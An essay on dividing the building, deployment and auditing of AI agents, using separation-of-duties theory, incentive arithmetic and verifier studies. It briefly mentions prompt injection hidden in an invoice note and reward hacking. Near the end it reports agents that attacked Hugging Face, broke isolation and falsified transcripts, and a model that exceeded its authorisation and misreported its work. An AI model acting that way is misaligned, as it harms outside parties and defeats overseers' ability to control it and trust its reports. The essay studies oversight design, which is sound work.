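# Separating the builders, deployers and auditors of AI agents

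## Who builds, deploys and audits an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with limited human supervision. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a browser, an email account or a company's purchasing system. One group builds the agent, another deploys it, and a third audits it. These groups may be three companies under contract to each other, or three teams in one company that report to the same chief executive.

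Whether a system counts as an agent is a matter of degree. In the 2023 OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues assess this by how hard the system's goal is, how complex its environment is, how well it handles the unexpected, and how much it achieves without human intervention. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use a similar scale in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* Their example at the high end is a procurement agent that reads invoices, matches them and raises exceptions without approval between steps. Their example at the low end is a classifier that scores an application for a human decider, which they think needs only a conventional model audit.

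A person reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it and can ignore it if it is wrong, so there is a last check even if nobody planned one. An agent with a purchasing account can buy something without anyone reviewing the decision first. Any check on the agent has to be added deliberately, so it matters who is responsible for adding it.

Shavit and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, and the company that ran the system could have required approval before any purchase. The user could have kept the authority to make purchases, and even the airline could have required a human's consent. Since each could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and the blame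 may fall on someone who had no reasonable way to prevent it.

According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the violations that organisations worry about, such as data leaving the company, are properties of whole sequences of actions rather than single steps. For example, an agent can breach an information barrier, a rule that keeps one department's data from another, by combining the outputs of two permitted steps. A builder who tests each tool separately and a deployer who approves each permission separately may therefore miss the failure, even if both work carefully.

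### The three roles

The builder is the team or company that trains the model or assembles the agent. Two companies often share this role, with one training a language model and the other adding the instructions, tools and connections that turn it into an agent.

The deployer is the team or company that puts the agent to work and gives it access to data, money or systems. The EU AI Act places duties on providers and deployers, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent chaining together several companies' systems has no provider for the chain as a whole.

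The auditor is whoever checks the agent, its builder or its deployer against a stated standard and reports the result. Deciding what to do about that result is a separate job. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), which is about agents that produce software, has a verifier gather the evidence and a human decide whether to release the program. With a business agent, the deployer usually makes that decision and will live with the consequences.

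An auditor may well use agents too. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that audit departments have begun to run their own, so as to test controls on every transaction instead of a sample. (A control is a check, limit or approval step that prevents a failure or reveals it.)

Who fills each role depends mostly on where the agent comes from.

| Setting | Builder | Deployer | Auditor | Where roles overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
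| An AI company uses its own agents | Its model and product teams | Its engineering, research or office teams | An internal safety or audit team, or an outside organisation | One company is builder and deployer, and also auditor if the check stays inside |
| A firm buys an agent from a vendor | The vendor, together with the company that trained the model if that is a different one | The buying firm | The firm's internal audit department, or an outside auditor whom the firm or the vendor hires | The firm is deployer and auditor if its own staff do the audit |
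| A firm builds an agent on another company's model | The model company and the firm's own developers | The firm's business departments | The firm's internal audit department, or an outside auditor | The firm is deployer and part of the builder |

The AI company in the first row can observe its agents best but has the fewest people with a reason to object to them. A firm that buys from a vendor has more such people, but it sees largely what the vendor chooses to show. Public information only partly fills that gap. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, also examines which facts developers publish and which they withhold.

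The firm that builds on someone else's model has the least clear role, because the agent's behaviour comes partly from the model and partly from settings the firm's engineers chose. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) warns about companies that carefully document every human approval but leave the configuration of their agents to vendor defaults and individual engineers. It recommends that whoever gains most from a lack of scrutiny of the agents' design should not control that design, and that a board risk committee, an internal audit function or an outside assurance provider should review it.

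A firm with six employees cannot staff separate departments to build, deploy and audit its agents. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) starts from the principle that an agent should not have sole control of the records about itself, and lists cheaper ways to approximate this: separate keys, independent maintainers, observers with read-only access, or an external audit service. These measures protect the records but do less to address the motives of the people who read them.

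### Separation of duties

The three roles are based on separation of duties, a rule from bookkeeping that nobody may both carry out a sensitive action and approve it. In a 1987 paper, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the rule to computer security and observed that businesses had followed it long before they had computers. Katzke and Ruthberg (1989) reprint the paper in *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

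Clark and Wilson give the example of a purchase split into four steps: authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. A different person takes each step, and payment should be authorised only if the first three steps were done properly. An employee who did all four could place an order with a company that does not exist, record a delivery that never came, and authorise payment. Her books would balance but would not match what was in the warehouse, and a computer with access only to the books could not detect the difference. Clark and Wilson argue that having several people each handle a different part of the real transaction keeps the records consistent with what actually happened.

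The rule can also apply to each transaction instead of each job title. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers on some days and issue cheques on others, so long as she never issues a cheque for a voucher she prepared. Nash and Poland, of the British company Gamma Secure Systems, call this type of policy dynamic separation of duty and report that it occurs in commercial practice.

Clark and Wilson point out that separation fails when people collude, and that auditors customarily certify a system on the assumption that nobody has colluded. They suggest randomly choosing the people who handle a given operation, so that a would-be conspirator cannot count on a partner. In later comments in the same volume, they rank having two people perform the same operation as the weakest form of separation. They consider it better to divide the work so that the people involved have conflicting motives, which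 makes collusion less likely to arise. They concede that a human has to judge whether the motives really conflict.

Their model, as the workshop summarized it, also bars the programmer of an application from using it in live production. This is an early version of the separation between builder and deployer. Someone who both wrote a payment program and ran payments through it could build in a private exception and use it.

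The rule is still in force, largely unchanged. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, restated it in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). The standards call for managers to consider giving different people authority over a transaction, custody of the assets and the accounting for them. If there are too few staff to make this practical, managers are expected to design alternative controls. GAO accepts that no arrangement rules out collusion entirely.

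### The invoice agent

A manufacturer that receives several thousand supplier invoices a month might buy an agent to pay them. The agent matches each invoice to the purchase order and the delivery record, and releases the payment if all three agree. If they don't, it passes the case to a clerk. The vendor that sells the agent is the builder. The manufacturer is the deployer, because it connects the agent to its order records and bank account. An auditor checks the agent against a stated standard, for instance that it makes no payment without a valid order and a delivery.

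Ghanem and Al-Bander analyse a similar agent, which compares orders, invoices and goods receipts, flags exceptions and drafts findings, but does not make payments. The invoice agent's power to pay brings back the old accounting problem, because the agent both records the invoice and authorises the payment, two of Clark and Wilson's four steps. In GAO's terms, it has authority over the transaction and, through the bank connection, some custody. If it also writes the only log of its actions, it does the accounting as well.

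Some of the faults that Ghanem and Al-Bander consider apply directly here, and different people are responsible for dealing with them. A supplier can hide an instruction in a note on the invoice that makes the agent suppress an exception, and the builder is best placed to harden the agent against that. The same invoice can arrive twice with altered payee details, so the manufacturer can insist that a person confirm any change of account. An employee with the right access can rewrite the log of exceptions afterwards, and only an auditor with records the employee cannot access would be likely to notice.

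One natural fix is to split the agent in two, so that one half prepares payments and the other validates them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft guidance describing this division in financial services. It also relays the objection that, while a human employee cannot approve her own request, agents that can approve one another can pass a request around until it comes back approved, which makes the separation a formality.

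Clark and Wilson's remark about motives suggests a further difficulty with dividing duties between two agents from one vendor. The clerk who receives goods and the clerk who pays for them can each lose their job, but the agents have no comparable stake. The conflict of motives therefore has to come from the people and organisations around the agents, namely the vendor, the manufacturer and the auditor.

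### Model developer, system deployer and user

Shavit and colleagues made an early attempt to separate the roles involved in an AI agent in a 2023 OpenAI white paper, which names three primary parties. The model developer develops the model that powers the agent and so broadly sets its capabilities and behaviour. The system deployer builds and operates the larger system around the model, which includes writing the standing instructions, connecting the tools and providing the interface. The user starts a particular run of the agent and gives it its goals.

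The paper's example is a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's own service. OpenAI is the model developer. It is also a system deployer because it hosts the model and its tools. The company that wrote the app is a system deployer as well, because it designs the interface and supplies the email template. The customer who wants a meeting arranged is the user. If the app company had also trained the model further on its own data, it might have taken on part of the developer's responsibilities. The paper leaves open how companies that share a role should divide that role's responsibilities.

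The word "deployer" can mean different things in the paper and in later work. For the invoice agent, Shavit and colleagues' "system deployer" would largely be the vendor, which is a builder because it assembled the agent. The manufacturer is closest to their "user", although a user who hands over a bank connection takes on much more than a customer who connects a calendar. They did not intend the scheme to settle responsibility in every case. They suggest that when an agent makes medical diagnoses, more responsibility may fall on the user if the user is a hospital doctor, and more on the app's developer if the product is a diagnostic tool for consumers.

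Shavit and colleagues do not include an auditor among their three parties. The omission is understandable, because they ask who could have prevented a harm and who should answer for it, and an auditor is seldom the obvious answer to either question. They want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they propose to find the responsible party by asking who departed from agreed good practice. But somebody has to establish who did, and neither the vendor nor the manufacturer is a good choice if each keeps its own logs and blames the other for a payment to a false supplier.

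### Testing, evaluation, audit and certification

People use these four words loosely, and a vendor that has done the first sometimes sells it as the last.

Testing means running the agent on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. For example, the vendor feeds it a hundred invoices, including ten duplicates, and counts how many duplicates it pays. Evaluation means judging how capable or safe the agent is for some purpose, using tests and other evidence, with or without a fixed pass mark. An audit compares the agent, or the conduct of those who build and run it, with a stated standard and reports where they fall short. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that something meets a standard. Others can rely on that statement without repeating the work.

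An outside evaluator is an organisation separate from the builder that tests models or safety practices, whether or not it follows a formal audit standard. Much of the outside checking of AI companies is evaluation of this kind, and calling it an "audit" can overstate what was done.

An audit's independence is a matter of degree and is separate from its quality. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a way to grade the independence of audits, but they note that a high grade does not certify a system as safe, because a thoroughly independent auditor can still ask the wrong questions. For example, an auditor with no ties to the vendor or the manufacturer could spend a month confirming that the invoice agent reads totals correctly and never check who can change a supplier's bank details.

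## What each role gains and loses

The vendor that builds the invoice agent earns money when manufacturers buy it, so it earns sooner if it releases the agent sooner. If the agent pays a false supplier, the vendor may have to refund fees or settle a claim, and it may lose some customers, but the stolen money belongs to the manufacturer. Only the vendor knows which tests the agent failed during development and which tests nobody ran.

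The manufacturer gains because it needs fewer clerks to pay its invoices. When a payment goes to the wrong account, it loses the money and still owes the supplier. It knows its own business best, including which suppliers often change their bank details and whether the clerk who receives the agent's exceptions reads them.

The auditor earns a fee and usually hopes to earn another next year. If somebody later shows that it passed a bad agent, it may face a penalty and find it harder to win clients. It may have seen a similar agent fail elsewhere, and only the auditor knows how thoroughly it examined this one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on the most advanced AI systems own shares in the companies that make them. Some auditors may therefore have a further stake.

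When the three roles are teams in one company, their incentives come from budgets and promotions instead of fees. A product manager may get credit for an early release, while another department takes the loss from a failure.

The gap in knowledge between builder and deployer is hard to close from outside. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* gives the example of Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to set up their own agents. HubSpot cannot foresee every setting in which its customers will use these agents, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. HubSpot had an outside firm try to break into the system, but published neither the method nor the results. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published internal safety results, and the compilers found no information about third-party testing for 23. Some of these companies may have run tests and kept the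 results private, and a large customer might obtain them under contract.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the vendor suspects a fault in the invoice agent. Further testing would catch it, but the delay would cost the vendor 2 million. If the vendor ships without further testing, the fault has a 5% chance of causing 100 million in harm, so the expected harm is 5 million. If everyone's losses count, the vendor should test.

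But the vendor would bear only 20% of the harm, an expected loss of 1 million. That is less than the cost of the delay, so the vendor ships.

The manufacturer would bear 50% of the loss. At the true 5% chance, its expected loss is 2.5 million, but it hasn't seen the test data and puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to lose 0.5 million. If having the agent now rather than after the tests is worth 1 million to the manufacturer, it accepts the agent.

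The auditor notices that the tests are missing. Its client is worth 1.5 million in future fees, and an adverse report has a 50% chance of losing that client, an expected loss of 0.75 million. Passing the agent carries a 4% chance of a 10 million penalty, an expected loss of only 0.4 million, so the auditor passes it. All this can happen even if the vendor and the manufacturer are honest, though the auditor is arguably dishonest.

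| Role | Gain from going ahead | Expected loss, as the role sees it | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | 2 million | 1 million | Bearing more than 40% of the harm, or losing over 20 million more whenever the harm occurs |
| Deployer | 1 million | 0.5 million | Learning that the chance of harm is above 2% |
| Auditor | 0.75 million | 0.4 million | A penalty above 18.75 million, or a chance of detection above 7.5% |

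The manufacturer needs the test data. Making it bear more of the harm would hardly help, since at its own estimate of 1% it would only just break even if it bore all 100 million.

The auditor's 7.5% detection threshold can't be met if people only look into an audit after an accident, because the chance of detection then can't exceed the 5% chance of the accident itself. Meeting it would require someone to re-examine audits of agents that have not failed. Otherwise, the penalty would have to exceed 15 million, even if every accident were traced back to the auditor.

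Once it has the test data, the manufacturer could also pay the vendor to test. The vendor would spend 2 million to avoid an expected loss of 1 million, leaving it 1 million worse off. The manufacturer would avoid an expected loss of 2.5 million but give up 1 million of early use, leaving it 1.5 million better off. Any payment between 1 million and 1.5 million would therefore benefit both.

This bargain depends on how much of the harm falls on people outside it. In the example, third parties such as unpaid suppliers bear the remaining 30%, or 1.5 million. If they bore more than 40%, the vendor and the manufacturer would together save less than the 3 million that testing costs them, so they would have no financial reason to test, even if both knew everything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes a related point about insured companies. Even with insurance, people take some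 care to avoid accidents that hurt themselves, because money doesn't make up for everything, but they have less of this motive when the accident hurts somebody else.

Some AI companies defend early release as a way to learn from real use, and competition gives them another reason to release early. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) objects that somebody suffers the harm from which the company learns, and argues for a strong duty of care after release, with quick compensation. If the vendor had to compensate the third parties in full, its share of the harm would rise from 20% to 50%. It would then expect to lose 2.5 million by shipping, so it would test.

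A company that builds the agent for its own use bears both the vendor's and the manufacturer's shares of the loss. Its expected loss is 3.5 million and testing costs 3 million, so testing is worthwhile, but only by a small margin. In practice, the company will test only if whoever sets the release date cares about losses in other departments.

### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Whether that person cares depends partly on how the company rewards its staff. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them well. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests did not cover. In the paper's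 model, a strong reward for measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, as the critics feared, and a fixed wage can be better than a bonus even when a good measure exists for part of the job.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmstrom, 2018) gives a simple version with two tasks. The worker puts effort e₁ into quantity and e₂ into the firm's reputation, and the employer values the result at p₁e₁ + p₂e₂. The employer can measure quantity exactly but can only estimate reputation from noisy signals such as customer complaints. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus on each measure, at rates a₁ and a₂.

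If effort on one task doesn't make the other more tiring, the employer can set each rate separately. The best rate for quantity is its full value, p₁, but the best rate for reputation is below its full value, p₂, because a bonus based on a noisy measure exposes the worker to luck. For a single task worth 1 per unit of effort, the best rate is 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the worker's dislike of risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more tiring. This rate falls towards zero as the noise grows.

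If the tasks compete for the worker's time, the employer should also cut the bonus on quantity. A small cut from p₁ loses almost no output and frees time for the other task. In the extreme case, where the worker only divides her hours between the tasks, she puts all of them into whichever pays better, so the employer has to pay the same rate for both if it needs both done. If it cannot measure reputation at all, it should pay no bonus for either.

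An AI company can easily measure speed and benchmark scores. Good safety work is harder to measure because it mostly results in accidents that don't happen. Suppose an engineer has ten days left before the invoice agent's release. If she spends a day tuning the agent, its score goes up and so might her bonus. If she spends the day trying to trick it with doctored invoices, she will often have nothing to report. She may well spend most of the ten days on tuning, even if she cares about safety.

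Companies' published results fit this pattern. The *2025 AI Agent Index* found capability scores for 9 of its 30 agents, often without safety results for the same agents. This is weak evidence about effort, since companies can do safety work without publishing it. Holmstrom thinks a similar imbalance probably contributed to BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, where the company pushed for measurable exploration results.

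Deployers and auditors can both check whether work gets done more easily than whether it is done well. A manufacturer, for example, can count the invoices each clerk handles, but not the false payments that nobody noticed. An audit firm can more easily see whether its staff finished on time and within budget than whether they looked in the right places.

The AI agent can also be in the worker's position. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the 1991 result to AI systems that developers train against a limited set of evaluations. The distortion could therefore enter both when the vendor's staff decide what to work on and when training favours whatever the evaluation covers.

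The result is weaker where tasks don't compete. An agent that reads invoice totals more accurately will score better and make fewer harmful mistakes. The rest of the safety work does compete with raising the score, particularly when a deadline is close.

An employer can add a safety score and pay for that too, but if the score is a poor measure, workers can raise it without improving safety, and the employer pays for more of this as the reward gets stronger. The employer can also weaken the rewards for speed. Another option, based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to offer strong bonuses only to the first.

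This is a reason to separate the builder from the auditor even when nobody is tempted to commit fraud. Builders could keep their bonuses for speed and scores, while auditors would receive nearly fixed pay. The auditor's pay in the worked example is far from fixed, because 1.5 million in future fees depends partly on its verdict. The model also assumes one employer who wants both jobs done well, and that employer may not exist when the builder and the auditor are separate companies.

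### What could align the roles

The worked example may be too pessimistic, because it has only one customer and one transaction. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that provides a language model to several competing firms. Only the firms pay when accidents happen, but the provider can charge them more for a safer model. Competition generally leads the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may still spend too little, because its negotiated fees give it only part of the benefit. But its safety work helps all its customers at once, so the return grows with their number. With enough customers, the provider may do so much safety work that the firms don't need to add any.

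The same effect would change the vendor's decision. With three customers like the manufacturer, the vendor would expect to bear 3 million of harm, so it would test if the delay still cost 2 million. But a delay would probably cost more with three customers waiting, so the real effect is likely smaller.

Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic harm and assumes that firms know how much safety the provider has paid for, which the manufacturer does not know. Shavit and colleagues note that using the same model to check all of an agent's output could double the running cost, so companies that compete on price may cut monitoring. Competition seems more likely to improve safety when customers can see how providers differ on it.

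Concern for its reputation could also lead the vendor to test. It would do so if one publicised failure cost it more than 20 million in later sales, which isn't implausible for a large vendor. But this only works if customers hear about the failure and blame the right company, and if managers consider the potential loss in time. Holmstrom recounts how branch staff at Wells Fargo opened accounts without customers' knowledge to meet sales goals. The damage to the bank's reputation far outweighed its $185 million in penalties, but the prospect of that damage had not stopped the staff.

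Repeat business gives the vendor a reason to treat the manufacturer well if the manufacturer can switch vendors next year. But it can discourage an auditor from reporting problems, since the client who decides on renewal may want to hide them.

Professional norms don't have to be very strong to change the auditor's choice. The gap between its two expected losses is 0.35 million, so a partner who would give up that much to avoid signing a misleading report would write an honest one. Holmstrom allows for this reluctance, but in his account people overcome it when the reward is large enough. If the client were worth 5 million in future fees, the gap would be 2.1 million.

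Liability rules affect how much of the loss the builder bears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out the economic argument that the loss should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. Where several parties could reduce it, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to do too little. A contract can divide the loss between vendor and manufacturer, but it does not cover an unpaid supplier. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding an agent's provider responsible when the agent exceeds its authorisation or the provider fails to keep the required logs. The account holder would be responsible for knowingly overriding the required warnings.

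Somebody still has to find out which of these happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it uncertain whether existing liability rules are adequate, partly because harms are hard to trace to a particular design choice and companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. If investigators could trace only half of all failures to the vendor, the vendor would have to bear 80% of the harm in those cases, instead of 40%, for testing to be worth the money. A vendor with 10 million in assets couldn't pay that much anyway. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond, which would help cover the shortfall.

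Regulating only one of the roles may backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist who adapts its technology. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer cuts its own effort and leaves the specialist to make up for it. Suitable standards for both can raise safety and leave both better off. Tsoy does not find this backfiring effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler cost function and lack of competition between specialists. Both results are theoretical, so it is hard to know which better describes how AI companies behave.

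### The people who oversee agents

A company with good reasons to catch failures may still leave the job to someone who can't do it. Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks for *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

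These researchers had relevant expertise, and checking agents was their job. An ordinary user has less expertise, spends less of their job on checking, and may face a record too long to manage. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Their log was 7,230 words long.

According to Passi and Singh, a person can oversee an agent only if she understands what it can and cannot do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in before damage spreads. They found that builders tend to provide ways to step in, such as pause buttons and requests for approval, but put less work into helping users understand and observe the agent. They blame this partly on a market that rewards completing tasks smoothly more than doing work that people can inspect. Better agents may not solve the problem,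 because people grow complacent when an agent is nearly always right.

The person nominally in charge may take the blame for a failure she had no real chance to prevent. Passi and Singh call such people "moral crumple zones", an existing term that comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Their observations come mostly from one laboratory, so they are better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails.

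They recommend that deployers secure rights to logs and independent assessment before adopting an agent, and give its overseers time, training and the authority to halt it. At the manufacturer, the clerk who reviews the agent's exceptions would need enough time to look into each case and permission to stop a payment even when her manager wants it to go out. The manufacturer would have to pay for that time out of the savings it expected from the agent.

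## Why a builder's own tests are not enough

The vendor in the worked example shipped because testing would have cost it more than it expected to lose. But even an honest vendor that is willing to pay for tests can convince itself that a faulty agent is safe.

Builders usually test a model, fix the problems and test again before deciding whether to release it, as Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute explains in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). For the invoice agent, the vendor would choose test invoices, run them, fix the failures, set a pass mark and decide whether to ship. The vendor can go wrong at any of these steps.

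### How an honest builder misleads itself

The engineers who choose the test invoices are often the ones who built the agent. They remember to include duplicates because they wrote the code that catches them. If it never occurred to them that a supplier might split one bill into two, the agent may handle split bills badly and the tests will leave them out. Sion and April point out that even if the agent handles such a case correctly at first, a later update can break it without anyone noticing, because no test covers it.

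Old tests can also become too easy. By August 2026, models from the AI company Anthropic scored so high on its best task-based tests of automated research that the tests were no longer informative. Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Evaluators told NPR that they worry about models that recognise a test and change their behaviour to pass it. Safeguards can also stop working without anyone realising. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous content.

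People can misread results too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 that relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a small mistake the company had not caught itself. METR also wanted a larger sample and differently framed questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, METR no longer objected to how the company presented the evidence but still wanted a better survey.

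Fixing failures changes what the tests measure. Suppose the agent handles 90 of 100 test invoices correctly. The engineers study the ten failures, adjust the agent and rerun the same invoices until it gets all 100 right. Then they try 100 new invoices and it gets 93 right. The first score overstated the agent's accuracy by 7 percentage points, although every fix was reasonable. Sion and April define a similar quantity for software, the evaluation gap:

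Δ = Pr(the program passes the visible tests) − Pr(the program passes the hidden tests)

The visible and hidden tests come from the same specification, but the builder can see only the visible ones. Sion and April cite earlier work in which the gap between results on the two sets grew with the size of the program.

Builders who test their own agent may be tempted to set the pass mark after seeing the results. Engineers who would have demanded 99% accuracy at the start may accept 97% after six months of work. At 97%, an agent that processes 3,000 invoices a month for a manufacturer would get 90 of them wrong.

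A pass mark set in advance can still be too vague. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In November 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from a METR report and her reading of the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic wrote the threshold and also judges whether it has crossed it.

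The manager who decides whether to ship may see only a summary, such as "all tests passed". She can't tell from this that nobody tested split bills, or that the engineers had tuned the agent on the invoices used in the tests. She may make a sensible decision on that evidence and still ship a faulty agent.

### A separate verifier

As a remedy, Sion and April's October 2026 paper proposes that a verifier gather evidence about the builder's program and a human decide whether to release it. The verifier may also be an AI agent, and the human approves in advance what it must demonstrate. Much of this would also apply to testing the agents themselves.

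The human gives approval through a "Verification Contract", which lists, for each requirement, claims that a test could prove false and the evidence needed to support them. For the invoice agent, one claim might be that retrying a payment never pays the supplier twice. Since the contract exists before the program, the builder can't adjust the claims to suit the program.

The paper sets out five principles:

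1. The builder cannot certify itself. Nothing it produces, including its tests, is enough evidence on its own.
2. The verifier withholds its tests from the builder. It returns only examples of failures, so that the builder cannot tune the program to the tests.
3. The verifier writes its first tests from the specification before it sees the code. Otherwise it might copy the builder's misunderstandings.
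4. The verifier demonstrates defects but does not repair them. If it did, it would become a second builder with a builder's incentives.
5. The verifier states what remains uncertain. It reports what it has not verified for each requirement instead of giving one overall score, and a human makes the release decision.

These principles help only if the verifier is independent. IEEE Standard 1012, an engineering standard for verification, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. Sion and April adapt these to AI agents, replacing financial independence with "incentive independence". A testing team at the invoice vendor could lack any of the three.

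| Kind of independence | What it means for an AI verifier | How a vendor's testing team could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | It does not share the builder's conversation, reasoning or files, and may use a different model | The testers learn what the agent should do from the engineers who built it |
| Managerial | The builder's process cannot start, configure or stop it | The product manager can cancel a test |
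| Financial (incentive) | Its objective does not depend on the builder's success | The testers earn a bonus if the agent ships on time |

Sion and April tested part of this proposal in a preregistered experiment. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model, build three small programs, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. For each program, they gave the model a ten-requirement specification and some visible tests, and the model also wrote its own tests.

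To see how good these tests were, Sion and April used 46 faults. Each fault was a small change to a correct program, and the visible tests caught none of them. Sion and April wrote 14 of the faults themselves, and two AI models from other companies wrote the rest. They ran the experiment five times for each program and compared the builder's tests with those of separate verifiers, which started without the builder's conversation.

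| Who wrote the tests | What they were based on | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% |
| Separate verifier, same model | Specification only | 90.6% |
| Separate verifier, same model | Specification and code | 93.7% |
| Separate verifier, same model | Specification first, code afterwards | 95.4% |
| Separate verifier, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI | Specification first, code afterwards | 85.1% |

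The improvement from 85.1% to 95.4% is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction), but it comes from a few faults. The separate verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. On the equipment program, both caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

One of the faults tied a payment's retry key to the login session instead of the user, so a retry from a new session could pay twice. The builder's program handled this correctly, but the builder's tests never checked this case. Those tests missed this fault and a similar one in all ten attempts, while the separate verifier caught them in six.

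In this experiment, starting fresh helped more than switching models. GPT-5.5 caught no more faults than the builder, perhaps because it was a weaker tester. One pair of models is too little evidence to tell whether auditors should avoid the builder's model.

The builder's final programs were all correct, so the experiment could not show whether a separate verifier stops bad releases. If the verifier's tests had decided releases automatically, they would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Most of these blocks came from a defect in Sion and April's testing software, which ran some tests without the inputs they needed. With the defect corrected, the tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

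The defect was discovered because the builder rejected the failure reports and kept its correct code. A builder should therefore be able to dispute a verifier's findings but not overrule them. The experiment left out the contract and the final report, so it offers no evidence about whether humans make better decisions with them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Tests can cause harm as well as fail to detect it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, to examine the incident.

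*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

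Honest mistakes at two steps of the testing process contributed to this. The test's developers unintentionally gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for ways to cheat. The isolation between the agents then failed. The agents also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. A builder that relies on such records would need another way to check them.

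The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. On the second visit, they asked how OpenAI had assembled the data. On the third, they received a fuller set of transcripts because they had reported gaps in the earlier set. Their questions improved the evidence, but only because OpenAI was willing to answer them.

OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They write that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

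The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them admitting that they might not have noticed if the model had lied. By Sion and April's standard, this reliance weakened the investigation's technical independence, even though the investigators were outsiders.

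OpenAI's own report drew partly on the outside findings. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication or check its claims, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI would have found on its own. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious cases, or at least review the investigations.

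### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the results of its own tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work.

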